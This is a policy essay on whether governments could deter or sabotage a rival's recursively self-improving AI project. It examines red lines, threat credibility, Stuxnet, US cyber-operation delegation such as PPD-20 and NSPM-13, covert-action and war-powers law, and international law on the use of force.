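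Precise lines have the opposite weakness, since a rival can stay within them and still advance. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, study how states exploit the gaps in different red lines to advance a nuclear programme while limiting the punishment. Iran did this after September 2012, when the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, set a red line at the UN against Iran accumulating enough medium-enriched uranium for one weapon. Iran kept its stock below that amount, partly by converting some of it into another form, and went on installing centrifuges. The red line may well have restrained the stock, but the rest of the programme grew.

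The Iranian case suggests that a precise trigger works when it is based on a quantity inspectors can weigh. It would work much less well for the degree of autonomy in AI research, which a rival could disguise with nominal human approvals.

Schelling's partial answer to gradual advances was to divide the threat into steps too. In his example, a man who wants to kick a dog faces a small punishment for each step he takes towards it. Each punishment is small enough for the threat to be believable, and carrying out the early ones makes the later ones more credible. A government could similarly add modest, automatic penalties for visible steps such as refusing an inspection, but these would miss any progress that involved no visible step.

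### Would a rival believe the threat?

A threat, however well worded, would not deter a rival that thought the response impossible or too dangerous to carry out. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a rival might keep going even if it believed the threat. It would lose its project whether it halted or was sabotaged, but if it carried on, it might escape sabotage and win.

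This is a strong objection to a threat that demands a complete halt and promises only to disrupt the project. It is weaker if the rival can comply by avoiding a recursion while continuing other AI development, as Hendrycks and Khoja intend. The rival then loses less by complying than by being sabotaged. But it would have to trust that its remaining projects were safe from attack, so the threat still depends on Schelling's implied promise.

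Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds a more practical difficulty. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also does not expect intelligence good enough to justify starting a war, and he thinks a state that reached superintelligence quickly might be able to block the attack. His objection about the number of targets is strongest against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry. Disrupting one leading project would require much less, provided the attacker knew where the work was.

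Wildeford and Delaney point out that a rival could deter the sabotage. The United States has threatened nuclear retaliation for severe cyberattacks, so China might decide that living with American superintelligence was less dangerous than provoking a nuclear war. Washington could also promise massive retaliation in advance, harden its data centres and conceal its progress. If China had committed to attack and the United States to retaliate, neither government could easily back down.

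In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that North Korea bet correctly that nobody would escalate far enough to stop it getting nuclear weapons. He fears that rivals could disbelieve even a sincere threat over AI. IAPS notes that China has a particular credibility problem because it has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

In the review that IAPS published, Oscar Delaney estimated a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. These are one researcher's judgements, but if they are right, a binding Chinese commitment that made the sabotage certain would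 raise the chance only to 42%, because China might still not see the danger and the United States might still not back down.

Mazarr proposes the opposite commitment, in which governments formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. They would also disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve less. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience to discourage conflict. Like a response fixed in advance, a promise not to pre-empt gives up a choice, but a government could break it secretly, and Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between Washington and Beijing.

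### Stuxnet and the value of delay

Abecassis's main example of sabotage that only slows a project is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. By his account, it probably affected only roughly 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and had about 19,000 installed by late 2013. Some American officials thought the wider sabotage campaign had set the programme back by 18 months to two years, while other experts thought the delay was much shorter.

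Sabotage may also have strengthened Iran's resolve. Disney, in *Our Own Worst Enemy*, warned that sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations could help build a consensus in Tehran for a more provocative policy, possibly including a bomb. But in 2015, after much heavier sanctions and long negotiations, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme.

Stuxnet is good evidence that a sophisticated attack can leave most of a programme intact. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, because its makers kept it secret and made no public demand that Iran could have met to avoid the damage.

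An AI project might recover faster than Natanz did. Abecassis notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Physical losses would be harder to recover from. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

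They also argue more broadly that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't stop superintelligence. A rival that expects sabotage if it starts a recursion may choose a slower and safer method. If it races anyway, it must spend money and effort on protection that it could have spent on research. If it refuses to negotiate after several milder responses, other governments would also learn a good deal about its intentions. *Against racing to AGI* agrees that deterrence could buy time for technical safety work, but expects any such arrangement to be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving.

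Mowshowitz doubts that delaying a rival by a few months through sabotage would achieve much. A few months mattered little to Iran's nuclear programme, which had already lasted for decades. They could matter far more between two AI powers only months apart, where a six-month delay might erase the leader's whole advantage. Whether the delay made the world safer would depend on what the other state did with the time. If it started its own recursive self-improvement, the sabotage would only have changed which country took the risk.

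The reply also weakens the case for an automatic trigger. If a serious risk of delay is enough to change a rival's plans, a government doesn't need to make its response certain. It might only need to show the rival that it can respond.

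## Could pre-approved cyber authorities serve as a model?

A military cyber force would probably carry out covert sabotage and overt cyberattacks, the middle rungs of the MAIM ladder. The United States already gives its cyber force, Cyber Command, some authority in advance. Officers have used this authority repeatedly, so there is some record of how it works in practice. But most of the rules are classified, and only an early version has leaked in full.

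### Obama's interagency review

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, in October 2012, and Edward Snowden leaked it the following year. It mainly covered operations meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy computers, data or equipment outside the government's own networks. Espionage remained mostly under existing rules.

An agency planning such an operation had to coordinate with others, including the State Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies. Disputes could go to a committee of deputies and then to cabinet level. Officials had to consider the risk of retaliation, the intelligence they might lose and the example they would set for other countries. They normally needed consent from any country where the effects would occur, except in self-defence or for military action the president had approved.

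The president had to personally approve any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included loss of life, significant damage to property, significant retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to its economy or foreign policy. But the head of the agency that wanted to act decided whether an operation met this standard, and had an obvious reason to decide it didn't.

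PPD-20 also allowed a narrow form of pre-delegation called an Emergency Cyber Action. The defense secretary, or another agency head with suitable powers, could respond to an imminent threat or ongoing attack when there was no time to get the president's approval. The threat or attack had to risk loss of life or major, lasting damage to the country's essential functions, and ordinary network defense had to be inadequate. The response had to be nonlethal, no larger or longer than necessary, and unlikely to have significant consequences. The official had to report it to the president as soon as feasible.

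PPD-20 allowed officials to take only limited action when a situation met its test of urgency, whereas Eisenhower's instructions to his nuclear commanders contained a similar test but allowed them to use nuclear weapons.

### Trump's delegation

When President Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018, CyberScoop reported that critics thought its review process delayed operations unnecessarily, while supporters valued it as a way to consider all the possible repercussions of an attack. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, later wrote that the process had been "frozen solid", partly because other agencies wanted to keep control over the Pentagon. He also complained that the Pentagon wanted no oversight from anyone.

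National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), whose text is still secret, replaced the directive. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2018), officials said the memorandum would let the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence approve retaliatory strikes without other agencies' agreement, and in some cases without the White House's.

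Congress supported the change in that year's defence act, which became law the same month. One section, now part of the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, affirmed that the military could operate in cyberspace short of hostilities, including in secret. It also classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which generally keeps them outside the rules for covert action. It did not authorise any particular operation.

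Representative Mike Gallagher and Senator Angus King, who helped draft the act, described two other sections in a letter printed in WisPolitics' *Cyberspace solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture* (2022). One made it policy to use offensive cyber operations to deter hostile ones and, when necessary, respond to them. The other provided for "active defense" against China, Russia, North Korea or Iran if that country was found to be conducting an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of cyberattacks against the United States. In 2022 Congress used nearly the same condition in a provision covering any foreign power that attacks the government or critical infrastructure.

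### Biden's revision

In March 2022, CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities* reported that the White House was reviewing the delegation. The main dispute was over operations in third countries. For example, a Russian hacking group might use a server in a country that knew nothing about it, and the State Department wanted more say over whether to warn that country before Cyber Command disrupted the server.

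The agencies reached a compromise that May. Herb Lin (2022) explained in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* that the Pentagon could previously override a State Department objection without giving a reason or telling the White House. Under the compromise, it would have to tell both the State Department and the White House why it was going ahead. This gave the State Department a better chance to be heard, though apparently not a veto.

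CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* includes the best public statements of both positions. Gary Corn, a former general counsel of Cyber Command, argued that requiring the White House to decide case by case would defeat the purpose of delegating. Michael Daniel, formerly Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, thought the review should become broader and more senior as an operation became more destructive, diplomatically riskier or more likely to set a precedent. Corn is persuasive about routine operations, but Daniel's rule is more useful for unusual ones.

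The delegation still seems to be in force. In December 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* described NSPM-13 as governing who could launch cyber operations and how officials authorised them. The second Trump administration planned to re-examine it, but no result has become public.

### How the delegation works

Nobody outside government knows exactly what authority the defense secretary receives under NSPM-13. Under PPD-20, when a president approved a military action that included cyberattacks without the host country's consent, agencies had to coordinate on the targets, geographic areas, level of effect and degree of risk. A delegation under NSPM-13 may well set similar limits, perhaps with an expiry date, but the public evidence doesn't confirm this.

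Within those limits, the person holding the authority can make coordination and approval decisions that would otherwise go to the National Security Council. CyberScoop reported that the Pentagon became used to giving the State Department and White House only a pro forma briefing at the start of an operation. Sean Plankey, a former White House and Cyber Command official, said the memorandum included checks and did not let the Pentagon act unilaterally. Both accounts could be true if the main checks applied when the president granted the authority.

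Some operations still go to the president for approval. A member of the Joint Staff confirmed this in 2018 but did not say which ones. Lin argued that the government should publish examples, and suggested requiring the president's approval for any operation reasonably expected to affect a rival's nuclear command and control.

Congress mostly learns about operations afterwards. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations* requires the defense secretary to give Congress's defense committees written notice within 48 hours of such an operation. Its *Notification requirements for cyber weapons* sets the same deadline for using an approved cyber capability as a weapon. The committees also receive quarterly briefings.

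Lawmakers had much more trouble seeing the rules themselves. According to MeriTalk, the administration took more than 17 months to give Congress the documents it needed for oversight, and did so only after Congress required it by law. Until then, Congress had been overseeing operations under rules it had not seen. Jim Langevin, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that reading NSPM-13 had made him more confident in its safeguards.

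### Has it produced faster or better operations?

Officials say that NSPM-13 made approval faster, but have published no figures on how much faster. In 2019 a senior White House official credited it with "operational success", according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, told the Senate in 2021 that his forces had conducted more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election. Langevin had already asked for measures of success that went beyond counting operations.

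The best-known operation took place on the day of the US midterm elections in November 2018. Officials later told the *Washington Post* that Cyber Command had cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that had spread propaganda during the 2016 election. The disruption lasted about a day after the vote. Gallagher and King, who were defending a system they had helped create, wrote that the new policies had reportedly been used "with great effect" against Russian operations in 2018 and 2020.

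The operation shows that Cyber Command could disrupt a chosen target at a chosen time. It is much weaker evidence of lasting results, because Facebook linked people associated with the company to a new influence campaign in 2020. It is also a poor test of delegation, because the defense secretary had not acted alone. Trump confirmed in 2020 that he had authorised the attack himself.

More recent evidence has the same problem. In *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (2026), Sutton told Congress that cyber operations can achieve strategic effects and praised the combination of military methods that US forces used in Venezuela. But the president had ordered that operation, and her testimony includes no figures on how often cyber operations succeed or how long officials take to approve them.

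Faster approval also helps only if the operation is ready to launch. PPD-20 warned that an operation could take considerable time and effort if the access and tools for its target did not already exist. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a country that wants to retaliate for an attack may likewise have no suitable tool, or no access to the target it would most like to hit, and this gives both sides time to calm down. NSPM-13 shortened the decision time in the timing inequality, but officials have not shown that this was usually the longest part.

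No publicly known operation under NSPM-13 has caused a serious escalation. This is mildly reassuring about the kind of operations Cyber Command usually conducts, but it is much weaker evidence about the kind that officials still send to the president.

### Supervised private operations

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), allowing approved American companies to take part in cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. One official at the Justice Department and another at Homeland Security run the programme. They must coordinate, review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before it begins.

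The two officials can't approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. A company that discovers it has gone beyond its approved limits, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report this immediately. It must also give warning if it later believes an approved operation could cross the limit on harm. The company may have to put up at least $1 million, which it would forfeit if it broke its contract.

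The memorandum is more permissive about who counts as a criminal. Officials must assume that a foreign group is independent of its government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. This makes it easier to act against gangs whose government ties are unclear, but a company could also attack a group secretly working for the Russian or Chinese government without anyone breaking the rules.

*Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, finds that the arrangement resembles NSPM-13's review and approval process in many respects. But NSPM-13 was meant to avoid returning to the White House for each operation, while the new programme requires a decision every time. The programme saves time by having two officials make each decision instead of a large committee.

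| | PPD-20 (2012) | NSPM-13 (2018), as far as known | August 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Agencies after joint review, or the president | The defense secretary within delegated limits, or the president | Two designated officials |
| Fresh approval for each operation? | Usually | Yes, but often below the White House | Yes, in writing |
| What is beyond the delegated authority? | Anything likely to have significant consequences | Secret | Death, serious injury or a use of force |

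The programme has no public results yet, and its first report isn't due until February 2027. It is also unclear who will run the operations. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) points to wording that suggests government staff will carry them out, with companies proposing targets and supplying tools. Leonard Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that large companies will join while the legal and operational risks remain poorly defined.

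### Would these rules allow an attack on an AI project?

Suppose US intelligence concluded that a Chinese laboratory had begun an intelligence recursion, and Cyber Command had a way to disrupt it. Under PPD-20, the operation would have needed the president's approval, because China would probably retaliate and relations would certainly suffer. The emergency exception would not have applied, since it excluded operations likely to have significant consequences.

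Officials can't publicly say how NSPM-13 would treat the same operation, but Lin's reasoning suggests that it should also go to the president. He argues that presidents keep control of nuclear weapons because using them involves strategic trade-offs and a risk of escalation. Most cyber operations involve less of both, and attackers can often keep the effects very small. An attack on what Beijing considered its most important technology project would involve both, even if it damaged only a few machines.

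These authorities also mostly apply after someone else has acted. The Congressional Research Service describes the Pentagon's policy of "defending forward" as stopping malicious cyber activity at its source. Congress tied its strongest provisions to a continuing campaign of attacks. An AI laboratory's research would not meet that condition.

Operations against hackers also require faster decisions. A hacker can move to another server within hours, so waiting for a White House meeting may mean losing the target. A recursion would be slower. Cyber Command could still lose its access to the laboratory suddenly, for example if an engineer fixed the flaw it relied on, but that would only be a reason to call the president quickly.

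The biggest difference may be that cyber operations are repeated, while an attack on a rival's leading AI project might happen only once. If one in ten cyber operations caused a diplomatic problem, a force conducting two dozen a year would expect two or three such problems, and its overseers could tighten the rules. PPD-20 directed officials to explain their decisions so that those decisions could guide similar proposals later. Officials planning an attack on an AI project would have no earlier cases to learn from, and a report to Congress 48 hours later could not undo a mistake.

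The calming effect that the Council on Foreign Relations describes would also be less reliable. Sutton testified that Chinese hackers have already placed disruptive capabilities inside critical American infrastructure. If so, Beijing would not have to spend months finding a way to retaliate.

### What a government could borrow

PPD-20's most useful idea is to limit delegated authority by an operation's likely consequences, including the rival's response. A rule that allowed any "cyber disruption" of an AI project would cover both a brief slowdown and the destruction of a data centre. A government could instead bar subordinates from approving any operation likely to provoke serious retaliation. Someone outside the agency proposing the operation should judge how likely that is, and the rule should include examples, as Lin recommends.

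The August memorandum also requires written approval for each operation and a halt when something goes wrong. Both rules would suit AI sabotage, with the head of government giving the approval. The memorandum's presumption about criminal groups would not be suitable, because officials should assume that an AI project is ordinary research until they have good evidence of a recursion.

Delegated authority is also easy to withdraw. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth paused Cyber Command's offensive operations against Russia without affecting other agencies' operations, according to 23ABC's *Defense Secretary Hegseth pauses the Pentagon's offensive cyberoperations against Russia*. An AI arrangement would need to be just as easy to pause, especially during negotiations. But a public threat would deter less if one minister could suspend it overnight.

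Reporting to Congress would have to come earlier than it does for ordinary cyber operations. Selected members could review the rules and planned responses before a crisis, when their objections could still change the plans. Congress's long wait to see NSPM-13 suggests that a law would have to guarantee this review.

Even preparation is hard to delegate safely. PPD-20 ordered officials to identify foreign systems that the United States should maintain offensive capabilities against, and to propose when to use those capabilities. A similar plan for AI would require early access to a rival laboratory's network, and breaking in to spy can look the same as breaking in to sabotage. Sutton treats China's presence in American infrastructure as preparation for a possible conflict, and Beijing would probably see American access to its AI laboratories the same way.

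Cyber delegation fits the theft of an AI model much better than it fits a rival's breakthrough. If foreign hackers were copying the weights of an American company's most capable model, Cyber Command would be responding to an attack already under way. Disrupting the servers the hackers were using could be limited and reversible, and an hour's delay might let them finish. The defense secretary could reasonably have advance authority to stop the theft, even if only the president could order an attack on the laboratory meant to receive the weights.

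## What legal authority would a government already have to act?

An American president who wanted to disrupt a rival's AI project could probably authorise the operation within hours under US law, at least as the executive branch interprets it. But international law prohibits using force against a country that has not attacked anyone and is not about to, and an intelligence recursion is hard to fit into any recognised exception.

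### Covert action

US law treats spying on a foreign laboratory differently from sabotaging it. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines a covert action as an activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The definition excludes activities whose main purpose is gathering intelligence. The CIA could therefore break into a rival's network to watch its research without following the covert action rules, but would have to follow them before slowing that research down.

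The president must personally determine that a covert action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must set this out in a written finding that names the agencies taking part. If there is no time to write one, the president can decide at once, as long as someone records the decision and turns it into a finding within 48 hours. Except in that emergency case, a finding can't approve an action that has already happened. No finding can authorise a breach of the Constitution or a US statute.

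The president normally reports the finding to the congressional intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president can tell only eight congressional leaders, or tell Congress afterwards and explain the delay. Congress cannot veto the action, so these rules would take up very little of the time available to decide.

The covert action statutes seem to leave room for pre-delegation. A president could sign a finding today that covers future recursive self-improvement by an AI, and let the CIA choose when to act. The law provides for later operations under an existing finding and requires notice to Congress of any significant one. Sabotaging a Chinese AI laboratory would surely count as significant, because one test is whether exposure could seriously damage diplomatic relations.

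A covert action can be violent. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) lists the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as an example, so the same procedure could in principle cover physical sabotage.

### The military exception

The covert action rules don't apply to "traditional" military activities. When Congress created this exception in 1991, its negotiators said this meant activities under a US military commander, connected with hostilities that were under way or that leaders had approved planning for. The United States also had to be willing to acknowledge its role in the overall operation.

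The 2018 law that extended the exception to secret military cyber operations is looser. An operation can qualify if it defends against cyberattacks on the United States or is part of a plan approved in anticipation of hostilities. The law also covers operations carried out "as directed by the President or Secretary", which looks broad enough to include an AI project even if nobody expects a war.

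The rules for the same act of sabotage could therefore depend on whether the CIA or Cyber Command carried it out. The CIA would need a presidential finding and would usually have to notify Congress first. Cyber Command would need approval from the president or the defense secretary, and could notify a different set of committees afterwards. An administration that wanted few people to know in advance would have a good reason to use the military.

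Lawmakers have complained for years about how broadly the Pentagon uses the label "operational preparation of the environment". In 2009 the House intelligence committee objected that the Pentagon was applying it to secret activities with even a slight connection to a distant, theoretical military operation. The label would easily cover gaining access to a rival's laboratory in case the president later wanted to disrupt it.

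### The president's power to use force

A president would probably rely on the constitutional role of commander in chief to order an open attack, especially a physical one. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, applies a two-part test. The operation must serve a sufficiently important national interest, and its expected nature, scope and duration must fall short of "war in the constitutional sense".

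Two former government lawyers discussed the test at a March 2026 session summarised in Brookings' *Using military force in Iran* (2026). Ashley Deeks said the list of accepted national interests had grown so long that the first part ruled out few uses of force. Chris Fonzone, who ran the Office of Legal Counsel until 2025, described the second part as an overall judgement of factors including the risk of escalation, likely American casualties and the effects on the target country.

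A strike on one Chinese data centre might be over in a night without American casualties. But it would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory, so the risk of escalation would be far greater than in most operations presidents have ordered alone. If government lawyers applied the second part seriously, they should advise the president to go to Congress first.

Nobody could easily force the president to follow that advice. Jack Goldsmith, who once ran the same office, argues in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* that there are "only political constraints" on a president's use of force. He notes that courts have never limited it, and that Congress and the public have rarely done so until something has gone badly wrong.

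### The 60-day limit

Congress tried to regain some control with the War Powers Resolution of 1973. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), the president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and must report within 48 hours of doing so. Without approval from Congress, the president must end the operation within 60 days, or 90 if troops need the extra time to withdraw safely. The resolution states that it gives the president no new authority, although some people read it as permission to fight for 60 days for any reason.

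The 2026 war with Iran showed how flexible the deadline is. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and President Trump reported this to Congress on 2 March, which made 1 May the deadline. A measure to require congressional consent failed in the Senate by 47 votes to 53, and a similar one failed in the House a day later (Bomboy, 2026, *Does the War Powers Resolution debate take on a new context*).

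On 1 May Trump told Congress that the hostilities with Iran had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire in April. The US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports, and had fired on an Iranian-flagged ship on 19 April. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, finds Trump's argument hard to accept, because the War Powers Resolution also covers situations in which fighting is imminent. He notes that presidents of both parties have found ways around the resolution's 60-day deadline, but he still expects the deadline to have some influence, because a president depends more on Congress the longer a war lasts.

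Sabotage or a single strike would end long before the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. A cyberattack might not even require the 48-hour report, since the resolution doesn't define "hostilities". In 2011 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the bombing of Libya did not count as hostilities because the mission, the danger to US forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. A cyberattack on a Chinese laboratory would meet most of those conditions, but its risk of escalation would not be limited. The 60-day limit would matter mainly if China retaliated and a longer conflict followed.

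### Authority granted in advance

Congress can also approve the use of force before a crisis. In January 1955, as Chinese forces attacked small islands held by Taiwan's Nationalist government, President Eisenhower asked Congress for authority to defend Taiwan. In his *Message From the President to the Congress* (State Department, 1955), he warned that if he waited for the emergency, "it might be too late". He also hoped that a public vote would keep Beijing from misjudging American intentions.

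The Formosa Resolution (U.S. Congress, 1955) let President Eisenhower use the armed forces "as he deems necessary" to protect Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands from armed attack. Eisenhower had promised to act only against such an attack or "definite preliminaries" to one, but the resolution didn't include that limit. The House approved it by 410 votes to 3 and the Senate by 85 to 3, and Eisenhower signed it five days after asking for it. The resolution was to expire when the president reported that the area was reasonably secure. No president did, so it stayed in force until Congress repealed it in 1974.

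The speed of the vote weakens the case for an AI version. If a recursion takes months, Congress could authorise a response after it begins, when members would know much more about the threat.

Governments can stretch standing authority over time, as US administrations have done with the authorisation that Congress passed three days after the September 11 attacks. It allowed force against those who "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or harboured the attackers. FCNL (2025), a Quaker lobbying group, counts at least 19 countries where administrations have used it, largely by extending it to "associated forces" of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The National Constitution Center's *Authorizing military force after the 9/11 attacks* cites a Brown University count of at least 22.

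The authorisation has no expiry date. Two members of Congress from opposite parties began a new attempt to repeal it in December 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), but the White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026) reported no change in its scope two months later. It still has limits. Anderson recalls that officials in the first Trump administration suggested it might cover Iran, but the administration did not use that argument even to justify killing the Iranian commander Qassem Soleimani in 2020.

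A reported CIA finding from 2018 comes closest to covering an AI project. Yahoo News' *Secret Trump order gives CIA more powers to launch cyberattacks* (2020), which relied on former officials, says the finding lets the agency approve its own covert cyber operations without going to the White House for each one. It was built around a capability rather than a particular foreign policy objective, as earlier findings had been. Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack* (2020) says the agency then carried out disruptive operations against Iran and Russia. The finding reportedly covered China as well. It is still secret, and outsiders don't know whether it remains in force or excludes operations as provocative as an attack on a leading AI laboratory.

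Some lawmakers have proposed authorising the defence of Taiwan again. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Taiwan Invasion Prevention Act* (2021) would have given the president five-year authority to use force if China attacked Taiwan's military, took its territory, or killed or was about to kill its people. ProPublica's *Taiwan Invasion Prevention Act* (2021) page records no action on the bill after its introduction. Senator Rick Scott offered a version as an amendment to a defence bill in September 2022 (Congressional Record, 2022), but Congress did not adopt it. A newer Senate bill on Taiwan does not authorise military force, according to the Office of Senator Cortez Masto (2026).

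| Authority | When it applies | Could it cover an attack on a foreign AI project? |
|---|---|---|
| Formosa Resolution, 1955–74 | Armed attack on Taiwan or nearby islands | Only as part of a war over Taiwan |
| 2001 authorisation | A link to the September 11 attackers | No |
| CIA cyber finding, 2018 | Secret | Possibly, if the attack was covert and digital |
| Taiwan bill, 2021 (not passed) | Chinese attack, seizure of territory or threat to lives | Only as part of a war over Taiwan |

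Congress would have trouble writing a similar law for AI. The Taiwan measures depend mostly on an armed attack, which is much easier to recognise than recursive self-improvement by an AI. Presidents could stretch a vaguer condition, such as "AI projects that threaten the United States", to cover ordinary research, just as they stretched the 2001 authorisation. If Congress did pass such a law, it should at least make it expire soon. Presidents already claim the power to order a limited attack, so the law would mostly serve as a public warning to the rival.

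### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The main exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Security Council can also authorise force, but the United States and China each have a veto.

The Justice Department maintains that the president can order an operation that violates the UN Charter. In a 1989 opinion, William Barr argued that the Charter doesn't by itself limit the president's constitutional powers. The department built on that argument in its opinion on the January 2026 operation against Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Fonzone called Barr's analysis thin for such an important question. Even if Barr was right about US law, the operation would still break international law, and allies might refuse to provide bases or intelligence.

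Only some sabotage counts as force. Governments usually judge a cyber operation by its effects, and Koh said in 2012 that an operation causing death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as force. Stuxnet, which wrecked centrifuges, would probably meet that test. Corrupting an AI training run probably would not, though some governments would still call it a violation of sovereignty. Destroying thousands of chips or a power supply would look much more like force, and bombing a data centre plainly would be force.

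How an operation is classified also affects how the victim can lawfully respond. Many governments think only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks that justify self-defence, but the United States has long held that any illegal use of force can justify it. By the American standard, a US operation that illegally destroyed Chinese AI hardware would entitle China to respond with force.

A state can respond without force by taking countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that become lawful in response to another state's violation. No general rule of international law forbids building superintelligence, so a recursion alone would not justify countermeasures. A treaty like the one drafted at MIRI could change this between its members, but it would not give them a new right to use force against a country that had never joined.

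### Can building a technology be an armed attack?

Training an AI system is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so a government claiming self-defence would have to argue that an attack was imminent. The classic test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamboat supplying rebels in Canada when British forces destroyed it in 1837. In the diplomatic correspondence that followed, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that self-defence required a necessity that was instant and overwhelming, leaving "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

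If the rival's recursive self-improvement took months, the threatened government would have plenty of time to deliberate and could demand inspections, impose sanctions or negotiate. The legal argument for force would grow stronger as the rival came closer to superintelligence, but by then sabotage might no longer work.

International practice has also weighed against attacks on dangerous technology. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it believed would produce material for weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) quotes the American position at the time, that force against a state is not justified merely because it has the military capacity to destroy another. The case for attacking a laboratory that is still trying to develop such a capacity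 is even weaker.

### The strikes on Iran

The closest recent practice is that of the United States, which bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again the following February partly to keep it from ever having nuclear weapons.

The State Department legal adviser's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (April 2026) argues mainly that the United States and Israel were already in an armed conflict with Iran, because Iran had been attacking Israel and American forces for years, directly and through armed groups. On this view, the two countries didn't need to show that a new Iranian attack was imminent.

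Just Security replies that Trump had publicly declared the June 2025 war over, and that the State Department confused the law protecting prisoners and civilians in a conflict with the law on when states may use force. Under the first, an armed conflict can exist after one side captures a single soldier. That doesn't settle who had the right to use force. For example, Russia was arguably in a conflict with Ukraine before February 2022, but this did not make its full-scale invasion legal. Just Security also argues that the war was unnecessary because mediators expected talks with Iran to continue the following week.

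The reply is persuasive, but the dispute matters less for AI. Washington's main argument about Iran depends on an existing armed conflict, and the United States has none with China, so the argument could not justify attacking a Chinese laboratory.

A footnote in the State Department's statement would be more useful to a government seeking authority to act. It argues that a country does not have to wait until an openly hostile state has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the last effective opportunity for self-defence may come before the weapon exists. A government could make almost the same argument about superintelligence.

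But the argument depends on facts that would be missing in the AI case. The State Department stressed Iran's repeated threats to destroy Israel, its past attacks and the known power of nuclear weapons. China has made no such threat against the United States, and nobody knows how much military power the first superintelligence would provide or how soon. The State Department also wrote that it was not relying on imminence to justify the war, so the footnote is weak evidence even of what the US government thinks the law allows.

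Administration officials had suggested that the United States could strike first because it expected Iran to retaliate against American forces for a coming Israeli attack. Deeks also thought this reasoning risked becoming circular, since it would let the United States strike whenever an ally planned to use force. The same logic could justify bombing Chinese missile bases before sabotaging a Chinese laboratory, on the grounds that the sabotage would provoke China.

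### Is a bid for superintelligence an act of war?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state's pursuit of total dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe the bid for dominance. In their view, a state that threatens sabotage is trying to preserve a balance of power, and its response can be proportionate when a rival is close to escaping nuclear deterrence.

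They accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger. They point out that the idea of keeping peace through the threat of mutual nuclear destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

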